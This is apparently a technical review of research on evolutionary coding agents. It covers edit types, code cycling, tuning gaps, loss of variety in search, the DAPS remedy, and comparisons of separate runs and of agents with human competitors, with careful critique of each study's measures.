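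The baseline also has to use the same prompt as the agent's run. *The Invisible Lottery* (2026) tested how small cues in a prompt shift a model's choice of algorithm. In a tree-traversal task, the share of recursive solutions was 0% when the prompt stressed memory use and 89% when it stressed readability. A baseline could therefore differ from the agent's run just because its task description was reworded.

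Suppose the independent samples for the circle task have an effective number of 3.0 families, the agent's first 20 candidates have 2.9, and its last 20 have 1.2. The search has narrowed since it began. If the last 20 still had 2.9, the agent's range would be about as wide as that of the model's independent samples, and a different selection rule might add little. A drop late in the run can be reasonable, since an agent that has found a good method should spend time refining it, but it is a concern if the score has also stopped improving.

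A second baseline helps locate the cause of a drop. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) studies chains in which a language model repeatedly edits a program, and each result becomes the next starting point regardless of its quality. If such a chain narrows as much as the agent's run, the model's habits when editing code are enough to explain the drop. If the chain stays broad while the run narrows, the cause is more likely to be the selection rule or the history in the prompt. With only 20 candidates per sample, chance can noticeably change the effective number, so both baselines need to be repeated several times before a small difference can be treated as meaningful.

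## Telling new algorithms from retuning and repetition

A breadth score compares candidates with one another, but it doesn't show what the model changed from one to the next, or which changes raised the task score. In the circle task, an agent could climb from 2.54 to 2.63 by finding a new way to place the circles or by trying one step size after another. It could also spend much of its budget deleting and rewriting the same code.

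### What EvoTrace records

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, built EvoTrace, a dataset of 121 runs of 100 steps each, to tell these cases apart. It covers OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, as well as GEPA, in which the model draws written lessons from past attempts, and EvoX, which also adapts its search strategy during the run. Six of the 16 tasks are mathematical problems in Python, including circle packing. The other ten are C++ problems from AtCoder, a programming-contest site where programs compete for the highest score. Two language models from Anthropic, two from DeepSeek and one from Google wrote the edits.

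Together the runs produced 10,672 different programs in 18,400 model calls. For each program, EvoTrace stores the source code, the score, any error messages, the parent program and the exact prompt the model received. It also stores the commands and libraries needed to run the evaluator again, and Pelleriti and colleagues left out every run they could not rerun this way. A log of scores can show that step 68 set a record, but finding out why takes an experiment, such as changing one constant in the program or sending the same prompt to the model again. EvoReplay, the software that accompanies the dataset, runs such experiments.

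### Which edits raise the score

The first check sorts edits by type. A language model compares each program with its parent and assigns one or more of nine labels:

| Label | What the edit changes |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | One or more numbers or settings |
| Local refinement | A detail inside an existing routine |
| Architectural change | A core part of the algorithm, in favour of a different approach |
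| Composition | Adds a component and keeps the existing ones |
| Efficiency | Speed, with the same results |
| Bug fix | A mistake in the code |
| Pruning | Removes a component |
| Refactor | The layout of the code, with the same behaviour |
| External dependency | Adds or removes an outside library |

One of the researchers labelled 200 edits without seeing the model's labels. The researcher's labels exactly matched the model's for 74.5% of the edits, which is good agreement for a task that allows several labels per edit.

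Hyperparameter tuning was the most common label, but the edits most likely to raise the score had other labels. Pelleriti and colleagues measure this with an odds ratio, which divides the odds of an improvement for edits with a label by the odds for edits without it. The ratio was 3.58 for external dependencies (adding or removing a library), 1.61 for efficiency and 1.55 for architectural changes. If 20% of edits without a given label raised the score, a ratio of 3.58 would mean that 47% of edits with the label did, and a ratio of 1.55 would mean 28%.

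The figure of 3.58 is weaker than it looks because it comes from only 104 edits, and external dependency is the one label on which the model and the human annotator did not agree well. The comparison also uses the parent's score, so repairing a broken program counts as an improvement. In the published example of a new dependency, the parent was little more than a comment asking someone to paste in the original program, and the edit replaced it with a complete optimizer built on the JAX library. In the refactor example, the edit only moved a definition ahead of the functions that use it, but the score rose by 9,248, probably because the parent did not compile. An efficiency edit had a recorded gain of about 9.2 × 10¹⁸ points, which is close to the largest number a 64-bit integer can hold and looks like a placeholder for a failed test.

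An odds ratio also does not measure the size of each gain. Tuning looks better among the edits that set a new record for the run, where it was 1.32 times as common as among all edits. It was also 1.27 times as common in the lineages of the final winners as among all edits. Pelleriti and colleagues do not list architectural change as over-represented in either group. Plausibly, a new structure often improves on a weak parent, while tuning pushes an already strong program past the record. Anyone applying the labels to their own traces should therefore leave out edits to broken parents and report how much each kind of edit raised the best score so far.

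### Code that comes back after deletion

The next check looks for cycling, in which an agent adds back code that was deleted earlier in the same lineage. The software follows the chain of parents, keeps a list of deleted lines, and checks whether each added line is identical to one on the list.

In one run on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible, a program contained this line:

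```
cooling_rate = 0.99992
```

The next edit changed the value to 0.99988, but the old line was back within five steps. Another edit deleted it four steps later, and it returned again after five more.

Across the 121 runs, the median share of added lines that had been deleted earlier was about 30%. The share rose during 118 of the runs, and the median gap between deletion and return was five steps. Pelleriti and colleagues also expected this cycling to jump after each new record, but did not find this in the 26 runs they checked.

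Part of the rise is built into the measure. The list of deleted lines only gets longer, so even an agent whose habits never changed would match more of them late in a run. The 30% itself also needs care. The main text describes these lines as identical to deleted ones, but the appendix says that the figure combines three kinds of line:

- lines identical to a deleted line
- lines that match a deleted line except for their numbers
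- changes to comments or blank space.

The middle category can count new attempts as repetition. If an agent sets a step size to 0.1, then 0.2, then 0.3, the line with 0.3 counts as recycled because it matches the deleted line with 0.1 apart from the number, even though the agent had never tried 0.3. At most 30% of the added lines were exact copies, and the true share may be much lower.

Boilerplate probably raises the figure too. The published procedure does not mention excluding lines such as a closing brace, `else:` or `return best`. If one edit deletes a loop and a later edit adds an unrelated one, the closing brace counts as a line that came back, and C++ programs contain many such lines.

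The format of a model's edits also affects how much cycling is measured. On one AtCoder problem, when DeepSeek's reasoning model edited parts of the program, 20% of the changed code was lines that differed from deleted ones only in their numbers. The share was 2% when the same model rewrote the whole program each time, and 44% with Gemini Flash. Comparing cycling between two agents therefore makes sense only if both write their edits in the same format.

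The software page of *EvoReplay*, by Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, describes a "structural-only" mode that ignores changes to numbers. This mode is better for finding abandoned ideas that return, and one can remove braces and other standard lines before running it. Someone still needs to read some of the matches, because restoring a deleted line can be the right decision. For example, an agent should return to an old cooling rate if the new one made the program worse. Switching between the same two values for 15 steps is harder to defend, and AIRA's debugging memory is meant to prevent it.

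### How many steps lead to the winner

Lineage depth is the number of parent links between the final best program and the starting program. In runs of 100 steps, the median depth was six on the mathematics tasks and four on the AtCoder problems. Half of the mathematics runs had found their best program by about step 75, and half of the AtCoder runs had by step 50. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that most of the budget went to branches that contributed nothing to the final best program.

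That conclusion is slightly too strong. The model can copy an idea from any program in its prompt, but the parent link records only one of those programs, so a program outside the winning lineage may still have supplied a key part of the solution.

A short lineage can also result from either broad or narrow search. An agent that tests 90 unrelated methods and then refines the best one five times ends with a short lineage, and so does an agent that tries 90 step sizes on the same parent. A reader can distinguish the two by checking the edit labels of the unsuccessful branches.

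### Replaying the breakthroughs

To test whether record-setting solutions were inevitable or lucky, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 cases in which a run set a record and gave a model the saved prompt from each case ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran, and almost none was identical to the original. Their median score was 0.76 of the original's.

The researchers infer that the gain in score is broadly reproducible even though the specific program is not. But the ratio compares whole scores, and most of a score may come from the parent. Suppose the parent in the circle task scores 2.600, the record-setting program 2.630 and the replay 2.605. The replay has 99% of the record score, but it recovers only 0.005 of the 0.030 gain, or 17%. One of the published cases shows the problem: the replays tended to go back to the parent program and still reached 0.96 of the original score.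 A better measure would be:

share of gain recovered = (replay − parent) / (record − parent)

With this correction, the test can help decide what to do with a promising prompt. If most replays recover the gain, the information in the prompt was enough to produce it. If one replay in ten does, it may be worth sending a promising prompt several times before moving on. Pelleriti and colleagues also provide options to replay a prompt without its history or with a different model, which can show whether old attempts in the prompt are hindering the model.

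### The tuning gap

The last check asks how much of a run's success tuning alone could have achieved. Any program can be split into a structure s, meaning its algorithm and layout, and a set of numbers θ, such as step sizes and cooling rates. One freezes the structure of a single program, s₀, and searches only for better numbers. The tuning gap compares the result with the best score of the whole run:

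tuning gap = best score of the run − best score of s₀ after tuning

A large positive gap means the run found something that tuning this program could not match, and a gap of zero or less means tuning was enough.

Pelleriti and colleagues estimate the second term in three steps:

1. A language model reads the program once and picks up to eight numbers to tune, with a range for each. It leaves out numbers that define the problem, such as the 26 in the circle task.
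2. The software moves these numbers into a block at the top of the program, so that it can change them without touching anything else.
3. Bayesian optimisation tests 24 settings with the original evaluator. The first eight are random. For each of the other 16, a statistical model predicts the score of untried settings and the uncertainty of each prediction, and the procedure picks a setting that looks good or uncertain enough to be worth a test.

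They applied this to 36 programs from the middle of runs. Tuning raised the scores of 22, left eight unchanged, and lowered six. They compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best program at the end of the same run, and 13 matched or beat it. The largest difference was on the Heilbronn problem, where the full run of 100 steps reached 0.521, while 24 tests of different numbers in one of its intermediate programs reached 0.886. The tuning gap is 0.521 − 0.886 = −0.365.

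These results support tuning a good program before running more search. They don't show that the search was unnecessary, because it produced the structure that the procedure tuned. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from better parameter values. Many programs for such problems make random choices, so running an unchanged program 24 times and keeping the best result could also raise its score. Pelleriti and colleagues do not report that control. Their procedure can also increase a program's number of restarts up to tenfold or its number of iterations up to fivefold, so some tuned programs may have improved simply because they ran for longer.

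On the other hand, the tuned scores might have been higher with more tests. Twenty-four is few for tuning six numbers, the median in this experiment, and in six cases tuning did worse than the original settings, which shows that the procedure can miss good values.

### Does tuning match search on other tasks?

The 13 of 15 result covers only mathematics tasks, where the choice of search method often matters little. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, gave ShinkaEvolve and two much simpler methods a budget of $20 each on nine such problems. One of the simple methods has the model write a batch of programs, shows it a random selection of those that ran, regardless of score, and asks for another batch. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems. On another problem, search had improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521,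 but all three methods reached 0.3482 once the researchers gave them a better mathematical formulation. Tuning may do well on such tasks partly because language models easily find the available structures.

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence from machine learning in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*. They used the language-model training task from Karpathy's autoresearch, extracted 14 settings from the starting script, and gave each method 24 hours of training time, with three repeats. The error started at about 0.991. TPE, a standard tuning method that never changed the code, reduced it to 0.9768, and Claude Opus 4.6, which could rewrite the training code, reduced it to 0.9770. The difference is far smaller than the variation between repeats.

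Freedom to invent new training methods therefore gave the language model no measurable advantage over tuning the original script. Language models can also be poor at tuning. When a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, could change only the 14 settings, it soon settled in a narrow region and reached just 0.9904. The best result, 0.9739, came from a hybrid that also searched only the 14 settings, with Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally overriding a numerical optimizer's proposals.

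Cloud routing is a counterexample, because new program structures led to lower costs than retuning an old one. *A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization* (Gallego, 2026) compared three ways to reduce the cost of sending data between cloud providers. Tuning a hand-designed routing method brought the cost to $317. A language model that wrote and revised whole programs brought it to $213, and a combination in which the model designed each structure and an optimizer tuned its numbers brought it to $169. The test differs from the one in EvoTrace, though, because the tuned program was a human design and not the product of a half-finished search.

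Gallego also shows how poor tuning can narrow a search. In a simulated game where a team divides its time between picking apples and cleaning a river, one of the model's strategies scored −0.10 with the parameter values the model had guessed, the worst of all proposals. After tuning, it scored 0.582, the best. A search that judged strategies untuned rejected this one and peaked at 0.480 with a different strategy. Under the greedy rule in the circle task, a new method loses to a heavily tuned grid for the same reason. Briefly tuning every new structure before judging it avoids this error.

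That remedy requires tests that take little compute. Gallego's optimizer ran about 100 tests for each structure, and Gallego notes that this becomes impractical when every test is a full training run. *InterEvolve* (2026), a system that writes reward functions for humanoid robots, divides the work the same way, running 192 simulated trials to tune each valid proposal. This is feasible because the trials run in parallel in a simulator.

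### Varied edits, few mechanisms

EvoTrace shows which kinds of edit are common across whole runs. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how the mix changes during a run. Its agent works like Karpathy's autoresearch, except that an improvement must exceed a noise threshold. The agent worked on four tasks: pretraining a small language model, teaching a model to follow instructions, training a model to solve mathematics problems, and improving a program of prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the edits in the main runs, which lasted 300 steps, with three to five repeats per task.

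The researchers followed four measures, which they call axes:

- *Surface diversity* is the average difference in text between the 20 most recently accepted edits.
- *Semantic diversity* is the number of active clusters among one-sentence descriptions of what the edits were for.
- *Mechanism entropy* applies the entropy formula to the 20 most recently accepted edits, sorted into nine categories such as optimizer, architecture and data.
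- *Corpus similarity* is the closeness of each description to the most similar of 1.1 million abstracts of machine-learning and language-processing papers.

On the instruction task, surface diversity stayed between 0.66 and 0.68 throughout, but mechanism entropy fell from 1.76 at step 30 to 1.18 at step 300, equivalent to a drop from 5.8 to 3.3 equally common categories. Corpus similarity rose from 0.60 to 0.72, so the descriptions came closer to familiar research. In 500-step runs, the number of semantic clusters fell by 50% to 70% across the four tasks. He and colleagues call this pattern algorithmic mode collapse.

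The logs of the pretraining task show how text and mechanism can diverge. Within the first 60 steps, one run changed an optimizer setting, replaced the normalisation layers, lengthened the training passages and added dropout, a method against overfitting. Between steps 250 and 290, the same run made edits like these:

- step 257: raise the warm-up period from 200 to 240 steps
- step 263: lower an optimizer setting from 0.97 to 0.96
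- step 271: lengthen the decay of the learning rate from 900 to 950 steps
- step 283: lower the learning rate and the weight decay slightly
- step 289: reduce the warm-up period from 240 to 220 steps.

All of the edits adjust how fast the model learns or how the optimizer updates it, but a text comparison counts them as varied because they touch different lines and variable names. By step 200, 74% of accepted edits on this task made this kind of adjustment.

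The finding doesn't depend much on how one sorts the edits. Entropy fell by a similar amount when three people assigned the categories and when He and colleagues redrew the category boundaries at random. A simple program that checked which parts of the code had changed classified 71% of late edits as optimizer or learning-rate changes, close to the original 74%. The pattern also appeared with GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.3 as the proposing models, and with a different code-editing tool.

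Variety did not recover in a longer run. On the instruction task, entropy had fallen to 0.94 after 1,000 steps, equivalent to about 2.6 equally common categories. This was a single run, so it is only weak evidence about how fast the decline continues.

The entropy figures cover accepted edits only. The model may have kept proposing architectural changes that failed the test, in which case the selection rule would have caused much of the narrowing. He and colleagues suggest three causes that reinforce one another: the model favours familiar edits from the start, small adjustments pass the test more reliably than bold ones, and the accepted edits then appear in the prompt as examples. Computing the same entropy for all proposals would help separate these causes.

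### Gains that disappear on other tests

To check whether the agent's gains were real, He and colleagues tested the improved systems on related benchmarks. For example, an agent that learned to raise scores on one set of school mathematics problems also had to show progress on science questions and harder mathematics. They audited the systems on one group of benchmarks every ten steps and left another group unused until the run ended.

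Only 38% to 49% of the gain carried over to the audit benchmarks, and 35% to 46% carried over to the untouched ones. In the 1,000-step run, only 31% carried over to the audit benchmarks.

A low share could just mean that the benchmarks measure different things. To check this, the researchers applied 12 improvements known to work, such as better position encodings, to the pretraining and mathematics tasks. On average, 93% of their gain carried over. Only 11% of the gain carried over from eight edits designed to exploit the agent's own test. The researchers did not test the known improvements on the instruction and prompt tasks, so the low shares there are harder to interpret.

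He and colleagues also ran a baseline with random edits, which is even more informative. They collected 200 edits from the model at the start, then tried them in random order and kept those that helped. Multiplying each method's gain by the share that carried over gives its approximate gain on the audit benchmarks. The first row of the table shows the reduction in prediction error, and the other rows show percentage points.

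| Task | Ordinary agent, own test | Ordinary agent, audit | Random edits, audit | DAPS, audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.142 | 0.058 | 0.057 | 0.108 |
| Instructions | 8.9 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| Mathematics | 11.7 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 8.5 |
| Prompts | 9.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 7.6 |

The ordinary agent gained about twice as much as random editing on its own test, but the two did almost equally well on the audit benchmarks. Choosing each edit based on earlier results mostly taught the agent to do well on that one test.

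In EvoTrace, Pelleriti and colleagues took 30 AtCoder results whose public scores had improved and rescored them on the contest's private tests. They report that the private score rose in nine cases, fell in nine and stayed the same in 12. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests and ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610.

### DAPS, a remedy for repeated mechanisms

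The last column of the table shows Diversity-Aware Proposal Sampling (DAPS), the remedy that He and colleagues propose. DAPS adds three components to the ordinary loop.

At each step, the agent gets several edits from the model (eight in the timed runs) and sorts them into the nine categories. It then draws one at random, weighting each edit by 1 divided by its category's share of recent accepted edits. If half of the recent accepted edits were about learning rates and 5% were about data, a learning-rate edit gets a weight of 2 and a data edit gets a weight of 20.

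The agent stores descriptions of the last 200 accepted edits. Before the draw, it discards any proposal whose description has a similarity above 0.85 to one of them. Discarding a proposal at this stage wastes very little compute, because the compute-heavy test has not yet run.

Every ten steps, a gate compares the gain on the agent's own test with the gain on the audit benchmarks. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the agent goes back to the last version that passed. It did so 2.7 times per run on average.

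The table below shows averages over the four tasks. Cluster loss is how much the number of semantic clusters falls between the early part of a run and its end.

| Version | Gain on own test (ordinary agent = 1) | Share carried over to audit | Cluster loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 1.000 | 0.44 | 68% |
| Category weights only | 0.992 | 0.58 | 46% |
| Memory only | 0.978 | 0.61 | 39% |
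| Gate only | 0.953 | 0.67 | 55% |
| Weights and memory | 0.986 | 0.71 | 28% |
| Full DAPS | 0.983 | 0.79 | 21% |

With the full method, the share of the gain that carried over to the untouched benchmarks rose from 0.41 to 0.74. The method added about 1.4% to the running time and reduced the gain on the agent's own test by less than 2%.

The version with weights and memory but no gate is the most informative about breadth. It never used the audit benchmarks, yet the share of gains that carried over to the untouched benchmarks rose from 0.41 to 0.67, so making the accepted edits more varied was enough to make the gains more general on these tasks. The gate alone raised the share to 0.62 while most of the loss of variety remained, so checking against a second test helps even when the search stays narrow.

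The explanation for why DAPS works is less certain than the overall result. He and colleagues trace the collapse to the model's preference for certain categories, and predicted that category weights would preserve more variety than the memory. Instead, the memory preserved more, with a cluster loss of 39% compared with 46% for the weights. In a sensitivity test on the instruction task, setting the similarity limit at 0.95 meant the memory rejected almost nothing, and the share that carried over to the audit fell to 0.51. But the weights and gate without any memory had averaged 0.74 across the four tasks, and the instruction task is otherwise close to the average. These two results are hard to reconcile, so the memory's own contribution remains uncertain.

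He and colleagues also tried DAPS outside machine learning, on a program that analyses server logs and has to run as fast as possible. They needed a new list of categories for this task, which they derived from public records of performance improvements. In runs of 150 steps, the ordinary agent's clusters fell from 11 to 5, and two thirds of its late edits were about caching or tiny speed-ups. DAPS raised the share of the gain that carried over to new data from 0.58 to 0.81, though with only two repeats.

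## Comparing separate runs to see whether an agent is stuck

Labelling edits and replaying prompts can show that an agent spent most of a run retuning one program, but not whether it could have found a better one. Suppose an agent on the circle task reaches a score of 2.60 after 40 tests and stays there for the next 60. The curve would be just as flat whether the cause was a limit of the task, a limit of the model or an early commitment to a poor approach.

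### What a second run adds

One way to tell them apart is to start the agent again from the same point, with the same model, prompt, evaluator and budget. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the second run soon takes a different path. If it reaches 2.63, then 2.60 was neither the limit of the task nor the limit of the model. A simple measure for each run is its shortfall:

shortfall = best final score of all runs − final score of this run

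The first run has a shortfall of 0.03 and the second has none, but the second may also have stopped well below the best possible score. Repeated runs can show that a plateau was avoidable. However, if they all end at the same level, they may all have missed the same better approaches.

The number of runs matters because good approaches may be rare. If each run has probability p of finding the better approach, the chance that k runs all miss it is (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.25, that chance is 56% for two runs, 32% for four, and 10% for eight.

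A run can also score lower than others without being stuck. It may just be slow, so the comparison should give each run the same budget and check whether the gap closes when the runs continue. If the test involves chance, as when it trains a model, the highest of 100 scores is partly luck, so scoring each run's final program several more times gives a fairer comparison.

### Eight runs on one contest problem

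Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same coding agent eight times on p171, an AtCoder problem. Their Microsoft Research paper, *Fork-and-Flush*, is named after a remedy that restarts the agent's conversation. The score compares the agent's program with a reference solution. Every run started from an empty folder with the same model and a budget of about $100 in model use. The median run took 80 hours, most of it spent running the agent's own programs.

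The eight final scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0. The runs plateaued at different scores for long stretches, and the gaps remained after much more computing. The evaluator always gives the same program the same score, so noise in the scoring can't explain the gaps. The agent in the 68.3 run was therefore stuck at a score that the same model could exceed, as it did in other runs.

Cai and colleagues found wide ranges on other tasks too. The last two columns of the table refer to maps of the programs, explained below.

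| Task | Final scores of separate runs | Map agreement, first method | Map agreement, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| p171 | 68.3–100.0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Polyomino packing | 82.2–94.9 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| AHC014 (AtCoder) | 7.8–59.8 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| p150 (AtCoder) | 109.1–137.1 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Job-shop scheduling | 7.2–10.8 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

On some tasks, separate runs reached nearly the same score. One task is to order table columns so that a language model can reuse as much earlier computation as possible. Single runs on this task averaged 26.90, with a standard deviation of 0.18, and none of the three search methods in the main comparison scored above 27.05. That looks like a real limit, at least for this model.

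In another task, the agent has to find the best order for 1,000 elements using only queries to a cost function. The best single run scored 30.3, but the same model reached 66.8 with fork-and-flush. Someone who compared only the single runs would have estimated the attainable score at less than half of what the model could achieve.

### Mapping the programs

To find out whether the runs used different methods, Cai and colleagues drew a map of the submitted programs for each of the five tasks in the table:

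1. They collected the scored programs from every run, removed exact duplicates, and kept 51 per run, evenly spaced in order of first appearance.
2. A language model rewrote each program as a functional description, detailed enough for an engineer to rebuild the program without seeing the code. The description covers the algorithm, the data structures and every numerical setting, and lists techniques that the program does not use. It leaves out variable names, comments and the layout of the file.
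3. The same model read three descriptions at a time and ranked the three pairs by how similar their methods were. It saw neither the scores nor the order in which the agent had written the programs. Such a ranking also answers the question of which of two programs is closer to a third.
4. An algorithm placed the programs on a two-dimensional map so that the distances matched as many of these answers as possible.

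The third step uses a ranking because "B is closer to A than C is" is easier to judge consistently than "A and B are 0.7 similar". This method also needs only a sample of the possible comparisons. Eight runs with 51 programs each would give about 11 million possible groups of three, but the researchers used 6,375 judgments for most maps.

For the fourth step they used t-STE, short for t-distributed stochastic triplet embedding. In a simple version of the method, the map assigns this probability to the answer that b is closer to a than c is:

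P = s(a,b) / (s(a,b) + s(a,c)), where s(a,b) = 1 / (1 + d(a,b)²)

Here d is the distance between two points on the map. If b is 1 unit from a and c is 3 units away, the similarities s are 0.5 and 0.1, and P is 0.83. The algorithm places the points at random, then moves them to make the model's actual answers as probable as possible. Cai and colleagues ran it from eight random starts and kept the best map.

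On the p171 map, the programs from any one run mostly lie close together, and later programs stay near earlier ones. Cai and colleagues use the term "idea basin" for a region of similar solutions that a run stays in after entering it. The name continues an analogy with gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small steps guided by feedback. They divided the p171 map into five basins. On AHC014, the two highest-scoring runs shared one basin and all the others were in another. If a quarter of runs typically find the better basin there, a developer who made only two runs would miss it more often than not.

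Distances on the map also show how far an agent moves in one step. In the polyomino task, which asks for the tightest packing of shapes made of unit squares, single runs used most of their budget on small moves. After the first quarter of its budget, no single run took a step longer than 4.4 times the median distance between consecutive submissions across all single runs.

### How far to trust the maps

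The researchers held out one in five judgments when fitting the map, then checked whether the map predicted them. It predicted 85% correctly on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A rule based only on which run each program came from, with programs from the same run counted as more alike, got 56%.

That rule could score low even if runs overlap little, because it applies only when exactly one of the two candidates comes from the same run as the third program. Otherwise, the answer is a random guess. If the rule applied to a fifth of the questions and got 80% of those right, and half the guesses were right, its total would be 56%. The comparison does show that the map contains more information than the run labels.

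A second check is to use a different algorithm, because t-STE tends to exaggerate the gaps between clusters. In the example above, moving c from 3 units away to 10 raises P from 0.83 to 0.98, so pushing groups apart improves t-STE's score even when their order is already right. Soft ordinal embedding, the second method in the table, does not reward this. It predicted 83% of the held-out judgments on average and produced similar clusters with less sharp edges. On the polyomino task, 99% of the programs from single runs stayed in the same basin.

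Distances on the maps are less reliable than basins. One jump in a polyomino run that used fork-and-flush measured 43 units on the first map and 10 on the second. Both distances were more than twice the largest late step of any single run, but a measurement of 43 units doesn't mean the agent moved 43 times as far as usual.

Neither check tests whether the language model judges similarity correctly. Both maps use the same answers from that model, which also wrote the descriptions, and Cai and colleagues report no comparison with human judgments. An 85% agreement means that the map reproduces the model's answers. If the model rates two unrelated packing methods as similar, both maps will put them side by side.

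The number of basins was also the researchers' choice. They drew the boundaries with k-means, which divides points into as many groups as the user requests, even if the points form one even cloud. The maps contain only submitted programs, so they leave out any very different method that an agent may have tried in its own folder and not submitted because it did poorly.

A run can also stay in one region without being stuck. Each program is usually an edit of an earlier one, so any search that refines its work would produce programs that lie close together, and successful runs stay in their basins too. A run looks stuck if its score is well below that of other runs and its programs remain in a region that the better runs didn't use. Even then, the map isn't proof that the region caused the low score. Proving that would require an experiment, such as moving the agent to another basin and letting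 it continue.

Job-shop scheduling, where the agent orders operations on machines so that all jobs finish early, shows why both conditions matter. The basins on its map overlap heavily and runs move freely between them, so Cai and colleagues make no claims about basins there. The standard deviation of its final scores is 9% of the average, even though they describe the task as having little variation between runs. The figure is about 6% for polyomino packing and 4% for p150, which both have clear basins. These percentages are a rough guide because the tasks use different scales. Still, the job-shop runs had noticeably different scores without occupying separate regions, so a gap in scores alone is weak evidence that two runs used different ideas.

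### Why runs differ most on tasks of medium difficulty

Cai and colleagues suspected that the differences between runs depend on how hard the task is for the model. Every run finds the best solution if the task is easy, and every run fails if it is too hard. Their research tasks were too slow and expensive to test this, so they used MAX-3-SAT, a classic problem whose difficulty is easy to adjust.

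A MAX-3-SAT problem consists of variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The goal is to choose values that satisfy as many clauses as possible. Random values fail to satisfy a clause only if all three parts are wrong, which happens one time in eight. The formulas had about six clauses per variable, so with 1,000 variables, random values leave about 750 of 6,000 clauses unsatisfied.

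The researchers ran three open models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on new random formulas with 10 to 100,000 variables. Each combination of model and size got between 8 and 32 runs that differed only in their random seed. They scored each run by its attainment:

h = (u_random − u_agent) / (u_random − u_reference)

Here u is the number of unsatisfied clauses, and the reference is WalkSAT, a strong conventional solver. A run that does no better than chance has an attainment of 0, and one that matches WalkSAT has an attainment of 1. In the example with 1,000 variables, if WalkSAT left 50 clauses unsatisfied, a run that left 400 would have an attainment of 350/700, or 0.5.

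The spread between runs was small when average attainment was close to 0 or 1. A curve fitted to the spread peaked at an average attainment of 0.497, about halfway from random guessing to the reference. All three models followed roughly the same curve, although a problem that was easy for the largest model could be hard for the smallest.

Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and their average is a, their standard deviation cannot exceed √(a(1 − a)). This limit is 0.5 at an average of 0.5, but only 0.22 at an average of 0.05 or 0.95. The researchers also fitted a parabola, which can have only one peak.

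Cai and colleagues take the result as a sign that the variation comes from exploring different idea basins. The experiment didn't test this, because it measured the runs' scores and not their methods. All the runs might have used the same method, and half of them might have made a mistake in it.

The result is still useful for choosing test tasks, because only moderately difficult tasks allow some runs to find an approach that others miss. On an easy task, an agent that tries one idea and an agent that tries ten both reach the top score, so the score can't show whether narrow search hurts. Measuring breadth doesn't help much either, since an agent that succeeds on its first attempt has no reason to look further. On a task the agent can't solve, a broader search only makes the failures more varied.

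A developer can check this with a few pilot runs. In the circle task, the grid program's 2.54 can count as an attainment of 0 and the record of 2.6358 as 1. A run that ends at 2.59 then has an attainment of 0.52, and one that ends at 2.634 has 0.98. If a strong model reaches 2.634 every time, circle packing is a poor test of whether that model searches broadly. It may be a good test for a weaker model, but test tasks go out of date as models improve.

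### Agents and human competitors

Comparing an agent's runs only with each other can't reveal a habit that all the runs share. It also can't show how much narrowing is normal, since people also settle on an approach and refine it. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared agents with people who had worked on the same Kaggle competitions.

They divided each run into episodes. An episode starts when the agent makes a new plan and ends when its code runs and gets a valid score, so failed attempts along the way don't count separately. GPT-5 then compared the plan and code with all earlier episodes of the same run and gave the episode a novelty score:

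- 0: a repeat, or a small change such as a slightly lower learning rate
- 1: a new combination of parts that the run has already used
- 2: something new within the same general approach, such as a different optimizer
- 3: a new combination and a new element in one step
- 4: a change to the approach itself, such as a different type of model or a different objective.

Three trained annotators scored 300 episodes by the same rules as GPT-5. Their scores had a correlation of 0.73 with GPT-5's, 0.64 with the embedding distance to the most similar earlier episode, and 0.50 with the average distance to all earlier episodes. GPT-5 has therefore been validated against human scores for this task, unlike the judge behind the idea-basin maps.

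The agents were AIDE with GPT-5, AIDE with the open model Qwen3-32B, and AIRA's Monte Carlo tree search with Qwen3-32B. Each ran eight times on ten competitions, for up to eight hours or ten episodes. The human comparison uses the records of 56 competitors in seven of the competitions. It includes only people who made at least eight public submissions spread over at least 60% of the competition. The table shows the slope of a straight line fitted to the novelty scores, in points per episode.

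| Competition | AIDE, GPT-5 | AIDE, Qwen3 | AIRA, Qwen3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness detection | −0.175 | −0.141 | −0.133 | −0.015 |
| Cassava leaf disease | −0.109 | −0.054 | −0.042 | +0.019 |
| Question-and-answer rating | −0.006 | −0.084 | −0.029 | −0.130 |
| Essay scoring | −0.084 | −0.076 | −0.032 | +0.020 |
| Pet photo appeal | −0.013 | −0.095 | +0.029 | −0.112 |
| Tabular data | −0.097 | +0.010 | −0.098 | −0.166 |
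| Ventilator pressure | −0.033 | −0.070 | −0.113 | −0.032 |
| Average | −0.074 | −0.073 | −0.059 | −0.059 |

The average slopes only weakly support Bhushan and colleagues' claim that agents narrow faster and more steeply than people. Between the second and the tenth episode, an average slope of −0.074 lowers the novelty score by about 0.6 points, compared with 0.5 for the human slope of −0.059. AIRA's average slope is the same as the human one, and in three of the seven competitions people's novelty fell clearly faster than that of AIDE with GPT-5. A falling novelty score therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent searches worse than a person would.

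The two groups also worked under different conditions. A human episode is a person's best public submission from one day of a competition that ran much longer than eight hours. The human data therefore leave out failed private experiments, and the strongest competitors often keep their work private until the deadline. People could also get ideas from other competitors' public notebooks, which the agents didn't have.

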